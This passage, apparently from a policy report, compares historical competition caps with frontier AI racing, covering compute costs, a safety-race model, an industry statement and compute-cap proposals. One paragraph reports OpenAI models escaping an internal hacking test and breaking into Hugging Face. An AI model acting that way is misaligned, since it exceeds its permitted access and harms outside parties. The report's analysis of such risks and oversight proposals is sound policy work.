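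The committee behind the proposal expected about 35 per cent of grades to be straight A's under the new rule, other things being equal, according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026). Wellesley's experience suggests that this condition will not hold, because students can move to small classes, where A's will be easier to get. The faculty also decided to award honours by a student's average percentile rank instead of grade average. Teachers cannot inflate percentile ranks, but one student can now rise in rank only if another falls. One opponent, the classicist Richard Thomas, feared "cut-throat competition" in small classes for a related reason. Results will not be available for some time, and the faculty will review the rule after three years.

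Yale's college dean said he wanted an A at Yale to carry as much prestige as an A at comparable institutions. Princeton's dean said his university had no plans to change its policy, whatever Harvard and Yale did.

### Signals for medical residencies

American medical students apply for hospital training posts, called residencies, through a central online system. A worried applicant can send one more application for a small fee, and many send dozens. Programme directors receive more applications than they can read and cannot tell which applicants really want to come. In the 2020–21 season, the specialty of otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) gave each applicant five signals to send to the programmes they most wanted. Applicants could still apply anywhere, but because they had only five signals, sending one showed a programme that they were especially interested in it.

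Pletcher and colleagues (2022) surveyed applicants after that season. Applicants received interview offers from 58 per cent of the programmes they had signalled and 14 per cent of those they had not. Much of this gap could arise because people signal the programmes that suit them best, so the researchers also asked each applicant which programme would have received a sixth signal. Those programmes offered interviews 23 per cent of the time. The gap between 58 and 23 per cent is a better guide to how much a signal helps, though it relies on applicants' own reports.

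A cap of five signals can make each one useful without reducing applications, because a sensible applicant still applies to many programmes without signalling. Otolaryngology later raised the number to 25, and orthopaedic surgery began with 30. At that level a programme can fill its interview list from people who signalled, so an application without a signal has little chance and applicants have less reason to send it. Applications per person have since fallen in specialties that allow many signals, but other changes in the same years, such as the move to pass-or-fail marking in a major licensing examination, make the effect of signalling hard to isolate. Applicants can still show interest in uncapped ways, such as by spending a month working at the hospital as a visiting student.

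Nobody has to police the number of signals, because the software will not send a sixth when the limit is five. None of the other caps here was enforced automatically.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning new battleships that none of them could easily afford. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the national budget. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, they agreed with France and Italy to stop the buildup. The treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, capped aircraft carriers separately, and suspended most new battleship construction for ten years. The signatories scrapped many old and half-built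 ships to meet the limits.

No agency enforced the treaty. Each government told the others when it laid down a ship and how large it was, and naval attachés could watch the shipyards. A battleship took several years to build in a well-known yard, so hiding one would have been very difficult. Any country could leave after giving two years' notice, and a violation would have freed the others to build.

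The cap on battleships held well. Britain laid down two in 1922 that the treaty allowed, and none of the three leading navies began another for fourteen years. Britain laid down its next two on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. We cannot tell how many the three countries would have built without a treaty, since all of them had war debts or tight budgets. The United States did not even build up to its full allowance in other classes of ship, and Congress authorised it to do so only in 1934.

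The competition moved to cruisers, smaller and faster ships that protected trade routes and scouted for the fleet. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, but all five navies now began building ships close to the maximum, because anything less risked being outgunned. Some designs exceeded the limit, including Italy's *Zara* class at more than 11,000 tons. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to settle the matter because the United States wanted fewer, larger cruisers for the Pacific, while Britain wanted many smaller ones for its long trade routes.

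The London Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and also capped smaller cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these new limits. Designers still found ways to add firepower within the rules. Japan fitted its *Mogami* class of "light" cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns and later replaced them with 8-inch ones. It also put heavy weapons on torpedo boats of under 600 tons, which the treaty exempted. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934 because it was top-heavy.

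Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a successor. Many of its naval officers had always resented the lower ratio and insisted on equality with Britain and the United States. By then Japan had also seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so the dispute was about much more than ships. In 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

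### Formula One's budget cap

Formula One teams build their own cars, and before 2021 the richest reportedly spent more than twice what the later cap allowed. The sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), limited each team to 145 million dollars for 2021, 140 million for 2022 and 135 million from 2023, adjusted for inflation and the number of races. The limit covers most spending on designing, building and running the car. It excludes marketing, travel, and the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid other employees. Engines have a separate limit.

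Each team sends its accounts to the FIA by the end of March after the season, with a report from an independent auditor. The FIA's accountants review them and can ask for more documents and visit the factory. An overspend of less than 5 per cent counts as minor and can bring a fine, lost points or less testing. A team with a larger overspend always loses championship points.

In October 2022, ten months after the first capped season ended, the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded the cap by 1.864 million pounds, or 1.6 per cent. The team had left out or wrongly adjusted 5.6 million pounds of costs, including some for catering and sick pay. The FIA accepted that the overspend would have been 0.37 per cent if the team had correctly claimed a tax credit. Red Bull agreed to a fine of 7 million dollars and lost 10 per cent of its permitted aerodynamic testing for a year. Its driver Max Verstappen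 kept the 2021 title, which he had won on the last lap of the last race. In 2023 Red Bull won 21 of 22 races, so the penalty did not visibly hold it back, although the team had probably done much of the work on that car before the testing cut took full effect.

Some effort shifted to work the cap did not cover. Several teams owned engineering businesses that designed road cars or racing yachts, and staff there could develop ideas useful in Formula One. In 2023 the FIA issued a directive to stop teams from using such work without counting its cost under the cap. The exemption for the three best-paid employees also let teams bid for star designers outside the cap.

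Race results show no clear trend toward closer competition under the budget cap. Mercedes won 15 of 21 races in 2019, the last season before the pandemic, and Red Bull was even more dominant in 2023, the cap's third season. In 2024 four teams won at least four races each, but in 2025 McLaren won 14 of 24. Even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to the cap, because the sport also redesigned the cars in 2022, gave the leading teams less wind-tunnel time than the weaker ones, and shared prize money more evenly. No similar racing series made all these other changes without a cap, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs. The cap also let rich teams keep the wind tunnels and simulators they had already built, and in 2023 the FIA let weaker teams spend more on facilities to catch up.

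The cap made owning a team more attractive, much as expected from the contest models in the previous section. The existing teams protected that gain by charging for entry. When Cadillac joined as an eleventh team in 2026, it reportedly agreed to pay them $450 million to compensate for sharing the prize money.

### Why some caps held better than others

| Case | Capped quantity | Ease of checking | Penalty | Substitution | Duration |
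|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, tutoring ban | All private lessons, later with exemptions | Hard in private homes | Criminal punishment | Illegal tutors, then licensed hagwon | 1980–2000 |
| South Korea, curfew | Closing time of hagwon | Easy | Sanctions on the academy | Probably private tutors | Since 2006 |
| China | For-profit teaching of school subjects | Easy for companies, hard in homes | Closure and fines | Secret lessons at home | Since 2021 |
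| Wellesley | Average course grade | Easy | At the college's discretion | Students moved to other departments | 2004–2019 |
| Princeton | Share of A-range grades | Easy | None | None clearly measured | 2004–2014 |
| Harvard | Number of straight A's per course | Easy | Not yet tested | Not yet known | From 2027 |
| Residency signals | Signals per applicant | Automatic | None needed | Possibly visiting placements | Since 2020 |
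| Naval treaties | Tonnage, guns and, from 1930, most other warships | Easy for battleships, harder for exact tonnage | Rivals free to build | Cruisers, then ships in exempt classes | 1922–1936 |
| Formula One | Most spending on the car | Slow, through accounts | Fines, less testing, lost points | Exempt staff and outside projects | Since 2021 |

Ease of checking helps to explain whether competitors obeyed a cap, but not whether the cap reduced the competition. An inspector can see whether a hagwon (cram school) is open at 11 p.m. about as easily as an attaché can see a battleship under construction. Yet the curfew left total hours of tutoring much as they were, while the treaty stopped battleship building for over a decade. The difference seems to depend on how well the nearest uncapped alternative could replace what was capped. A private tutor can teach the same syllabus as a hagwon, so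 a family loses little by switching. A cruiser could not fight a battleship, so navies that built more cruisers were competing for something less valuable.

A broader cap leaves fewer other ways to compete but is harder to check. Formula One caps team spending, which pays for nearly every way of making a car faster, so teams were left to seek an advantage through exemptions and accounting disputes. Auditing was slow, and its first important finding came long after the championship had been settled. South Korea's 1980 ban on private lessons of every kind was broader still, and the state could not monitor lessons in people's homes.

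Control over the prize also mattered. The FIA decides who may race and a college decides what appears on its transcripts, so both can change the rules when competitors find a way around them. The naval powers had to negotiate each fix to their rules, and took eight years to close the gap for cruisers. But this explanation is hard to separate from the others. The Chinese state had far more power over tutoring companies than the FIA has over racing teams, yet lessons still moved into private homes.

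The cases give less support than one might expect to the idea that unilateral restraint hurts whoever does it. Princeton held back alone for ten years, and its committee could not find any harm to graduates. Wellesley's measured losses fell on departments inside the college. People also feared that its graduates would suffer outside the college, but nobody measured whether they did. Both colleges are famous and could attach an explanation to a transcript, so a less prestigious college, or a company whose customers can leave in a week, might have fared worse. Fear of harm alone made the policies unpopular, and Princeton gave up its targets even though the expected damage had not appeared.

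The cases also don't show how long a cap will last. Wellesley's limit lasted about as long as the naval treaties, although the college could amend its own rules and the treaties bound armed rivals. Japan may have left the treaties because it resented their unequal limits, or it may be that any agreement would have failed once Japan turned to conquest. Nine cases can't settle such questions when they differ in the number of competitors, the breadth of the cap, the strength of the enforcer and the political setting. They are also unrepresentative, because people remember caps that caused a scandal or a collapse, and the cases exclude competitors who never managed to agree on a cap.

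## What escalates in frontier AI development

Frontier developers compete mainly by adding computing power, and keeping up costs more each year. According to *Trends in AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cost has grown more slowly largely because chips keep improving. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

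### The cost of staying in front

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, the run would cost $490 million. The number of hours is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different. The cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from earlier that year, is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The midpoints of these ranges give about $480 million, the low ends $130 million, and the high ends $1.2 billion.

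No reliable public estimate of training cost exists for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers keep the parameters private. In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 still had the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's data. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses the same data to show that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. If it had grown 3.5-fold a year, it would have risen about 18-fold by the time Grok 4 came out, and further since. Developers may be keeping their biggest runs secret or spending the money on something else.

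There is some evidence that developers are directing their spending to compute outside final training runs. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, probably because a larger run would have taken more time and the company was under market pressure. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of this spending at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest pays for experiments and other work, so the size of the final run is a poor guide to how much a developer spends to stay ahead. Evaluating the models adds a further, growing cost.

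OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly tripled each year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power to 0.6 and then to about 1.9, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, fifteen times the upper estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. A site on this scale takes about two years to build, so companies must decide how much to build before they know what their rivals will have.

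In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in that quarter, meaning they invested more than their businesses brought in. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. These sums overstate the cost of competing at the frontier, because much of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers or people using existing models.

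### The falling cost of catching up

A newcomer that only wants to match last year's best model needs much less money to enter. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the compute used to train Grok 4 would cost about $330 million a year later and $220 million after two years. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed. Many companies don't need to train a model at all, because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

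Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Between January and May 2026 the average lag was four months, or 8 points. The frontier has lately risen by 14 points a year, a rate at which 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month figure may reflect a burst of progress by closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

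In AI, reaching any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper over time, even as holding first place becomes more expensive. Schooling has no counterpart to this, since a sixteenth year of education takes a year whenever someone does it. The entry threshold in AI therefore depends on what customers want. A firm that sorts invoices can use last year's model, while a software company may insist on the best one available. A newcomer aiming for the frontier can at least try to rent chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

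### Where the comparison with credentials holds

Customers care about rank, at least for some products. Early in 2026 Anthropic led the market for coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* credits these agents with much of Anthropic's revenue growth, but reports that OpenAI caught up within a couple of months. Leads were still short in September, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. If scores rise 14 points a year, Astra's lead over Fable amounts to less than two months of progress. A leading developer that stopped improving its models for six months would fall roughly to the level of models that anyone can download.

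The evidence on staff and investors is thinner. Researchers have reason to prefer a company with more chips and stronger models, and investors pay for the chance that a company will lead. But investors do not always reward higher spending. The four big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after they reported their third-quarter results.

The ranking is also less strict than an employer's list of applicants. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable scored higher on software engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic have both seen rapid growth in revenue and funding. This looks more like Tullock's raffle, where more effort brings a better chance of winning, than an all-pay auction, where the highest spender takes everything. If so, a cap is less likely to raise total spending. The comparison is uncertain because, in a fast-growing market, a company can lose customers to the leader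 and still increase its revenue.

### Where it breaks down

The case for capping education depends on the last year or two of schooling adding less than it costs. Better AI models, by contrast, are often useful in themselves, whoever makes them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from changes in how often researchers acknowledge AI use, but these researchers were using the models to do mathematics.

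A company can gain more from releasing a model first than the public does. If a rival would have released an equally good model two months later, the public gains two months of use, while the leader may win customers who stay for years. This argument applies only to the order of release. But if competition speeds up the whole field, a cap that slows every developer could delay useful work by much more than two months.

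Unlike a degree, a lead in AI may also compound. If AI systems take over much of AI research and better systems do it faster, two developers following the same path two months apart would stay two months apart, but the gap in capability would widen. If progress sped up from 14 points a year to 14 points a month, a two-month lead would grow from a little over 2 points to 28. The follower might still catch up by copying published methods or hiring the leader's staff, and a shortage of chips could slow both. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. That measures how quickly they are adopting the tools, not how much faster their research is going.

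Racing can also endanger people who have no part in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models were looking for solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Companies trailing in the race can create dangers too. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. But polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though such polls would probably miss a few serious attacks on companies.

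### A model of rivals who cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can give up safety to gain speed. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

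A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win raises its expected payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose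 full safety.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning would then be slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams, so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead can therefore have a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

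In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
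| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, greater enmity and more information generally increase the risk in this model, but there are exceptions. If μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. This is because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and five teams are unlikely all to be weak. If μ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when they know each other's capabilities (42 per cent) than when each knows only its own (56 per cent). Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. They also see a case for secrecy about capabilities in some races, but warn that it can make agreements harder to reach.

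The model supports a common safety rule. With five teams, full enmity and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has an expected payoff of 0.08. A rule requiring full safety raises the expected payoff to 0.2 without changing any team's chance of winning. Every team would vote for the rule, though none would meet that standard alone, just as the hockey players would not wear helmets without a rule.

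A common objection is that safety helps a product as well as delaying it, since customers avoid systems that ignore instructions. If this benefit offsets half of the speed a team loses through safety, the teams choose s = 2μ/(en), and the 60 per cent risk in the table falls to 20 per cent. The model also leaves out governments and gives every team the same enmity. Chance fixes each team's capability, so no team can pull ahead by buying more chips, and the model describes risk-taking but not the growth in spending. It also assumes a single winner, whereas several companies now release similar models within months of one another. That assumption would be more realistic if leads began to compound. Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts.

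### What developers say about the pressure

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

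A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed. Willison gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a rough count in which the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

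The 70 signatories who left comments disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.

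They also differed over China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much greater threat. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to work together on safety. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried instead that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.

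The signatories know the pressure firsthand, but signing did not commit them or their employers to anything, and established companies might benefit from rules that hold back challengers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, welcomed the statement but thought it was far too mild and should have mentioned an option to stop.

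### Is the race overstated?

According to thezvi, other critics dismissed the statement as a bid for profit or a step towards international tyranny. A stronger objection is that competition brings useful models to the public sooner and at lower prices. Open-weight models support this objection, because they let people run for themselves what only the leading companies could offer a few months earlier.

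There are also signs that developers do not have to match every move by their rivals. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 as a flagship model with a smaller training run than its predecessor's, and thezvi cites Altman as saying that the company had at least partly halted work to deal with safety problems. But 2.5-fold annual growth is still very fast, and OpenAI seems to have chosen the smaller run to release GPT-5 sooner.

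Much of the capital spending may also be a response to demand. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as hot. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. A limit on data centres that serve paying customers would deprive those customers of something they want, while a limit on spending meant only to keep up with rivals might do them little harm. The companies' accounts do not separate these two kinds of spending, and the same chips can serve both purposes.

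## Caps on computing power

The same chips can train a new model, test ideas for the next one or answer customers' questions, so the effect of a cap on computing power depends on which quantity it limits. Some proposals limit the number of operations in a single training run. Others limit the number of chips or the processing speed a developer may have. Still others limit the share of a company's compute used for capabilities R&D, meaning research, experiments and training intended to make models more capable.

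### What each cap limits

A cap on FLOP per training run limits how much compute can go into any one model. A developer may still train any number of models and run any number of small experiments, improve its data and serve all its customers. The cap therefore leaves much of a developer's work unrestricted, since final training runs account for only a minority of OpenAI's spending on research compute. A developer that reaches the cap could even run experiments on the chips it had meant for a bigger run. In the contest models, a limit on the level reached lets challengers catch up with the leader. A cap on the size of a run should do the same, because every developer with enough money can reach it.

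A cap on chips, or on the operations per second they can perform, is broad, like Formula One's budget cap. It covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, so customers bear part of the burden. Developers can still decide what to run on the chips and for how long. A machine that performs 10²⁰ operations per second, about as many as 100,000 H100 chips, would complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in four months at full speed. At 10¹⁹ operations per second, the same run would take just over three years.

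A cap on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities R&D does not limit its total compute. Under a 15 per cent cap, a company that wants one more chip for this work has to buy almost seven and use the others for something else. If customers pay enough to cover the cost of those other chips, the cap does little to discourage buying them. A company with twice its rival's total compute can still use twice as much for capabilities R&D, so this kind of cap preserves the leader's advantage.

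### The proposed thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The others are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' 2025 plan for a "pause button".

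| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Speed banned above | Training runs monitored or licensed above | Speed monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | None | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
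| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is 500 times MIRI's limit but half the 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose. No training run with a public estimate has yet reached 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti and Aguirre also propose limits on computing speed, which could matter much sooner. The Colossus 2 data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which is already 15 times Aguirre's speed limit and 150 times Miotti's if those limits apply to a whole data centre.

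Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. They set their limit low, at 10²⁴ FLOP, because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. At Grok 4's price per operation, a run of that size costs about $1 million, so the ban would affect many companies far from the frontier. It would have ruled out the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about four and five times the compute it allows.

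### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries, and a technical body would run it from day to day.

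The draft agreement would bar anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training, meaning further training of a model after its main run, would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. The draft treats any new training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. xAI could therefore keep selling access to Grok 4, but any further training run could use only a five-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

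Developers would need no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would first have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

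The draft also closes a loophole in how operations are counted. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that low-precision operations should count for less. The draft therefore counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

The coalition would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, to make secret training impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform 10²² operations in a week, 10²³ in about ten weeks and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore break the permission rule quickly, but would need a long time to reach the main limit. Linking several small clusters would not get around the ban, because the draft counts chips that work together on a job as one group. The arrangement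 depends on tracking chips and inspecting their use.

Governments would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would try not to restrict specialised AI. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, so governments could keep track of them. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative here because better algorithms would otherwise keep improving capabilities.

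These research limits lack much of the simplicity that makes a compute cap attractive. An official can compare a count of operations with 10²⁴, but has to use judgement to decide whether a new training method will improve medical software, general AI or both. The permission rule would also be a burden, because two governments would have to send inspectors to approve projects that a university department could afford. A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $10,000 at Grok 4's price per operation.

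### Moving compute from research to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is a milder proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It calls for developers to publish how they divide their compute, subject to an independent audit, and then to move some of it away from capabilities R&D. In its example, a company cuts capabilities R&D from 64 per cent of its compute to about 20 per cent. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, while screening for misuse and other research, including safety, each rise from 4 to 11 per cent. About 7 per cent is idle before the move. The company could keep all its chips and earn money from more of them.

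Larsen and Dean would count any research that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. They would also count the company's own use of AI models to help with that research, and any customer service whose output later goes into training. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline.

They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to adopt a more durable policy. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

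The cap's main weakness is that it limits only the share of a company's compute used for capabilities R&D, while the total keeps growing. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 per cent initially reduces the compute used for capabilities by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the amount used for capabilities returns to its starting level after about 19 months, in August 2028. If the total triples each year, as OpenAI's did up to the end of 2025, this takes 16 months.

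The company's compute for capabilities would still lag 19 months behind what it could have been without the cap, but the lag would not grow. To hold that compute at its starting level, a regulator would have to keep reducing the share, to 26 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three. A 15 per cent cap is stricter than this schedule at first and looser later. A limit set in chip-hours would avoid these repeated reductions, but it would hold the largest companies back most unless large and small companies had separate figures.

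*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the government set minimum shares of compute for uses other than capabilities work. Developers might have to devote 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be funding work that benefits its rivals. The project's model still assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. If a company cut its capabilities share from 64 to 5 per cent while its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, growth would offset the cut after 33 months, or after 24 months if safety research advances capabilities by the assumed amount.

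### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap permits more capable models over time. Effective compute reflects what a training run can achieve, and is calculated by multiplying the run's FLOP by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at C must fall to C/gᵗ after t years to keep effective compute constant. The table applies this formula to a cap that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP.

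| Yearly growth in efficiency | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Cap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

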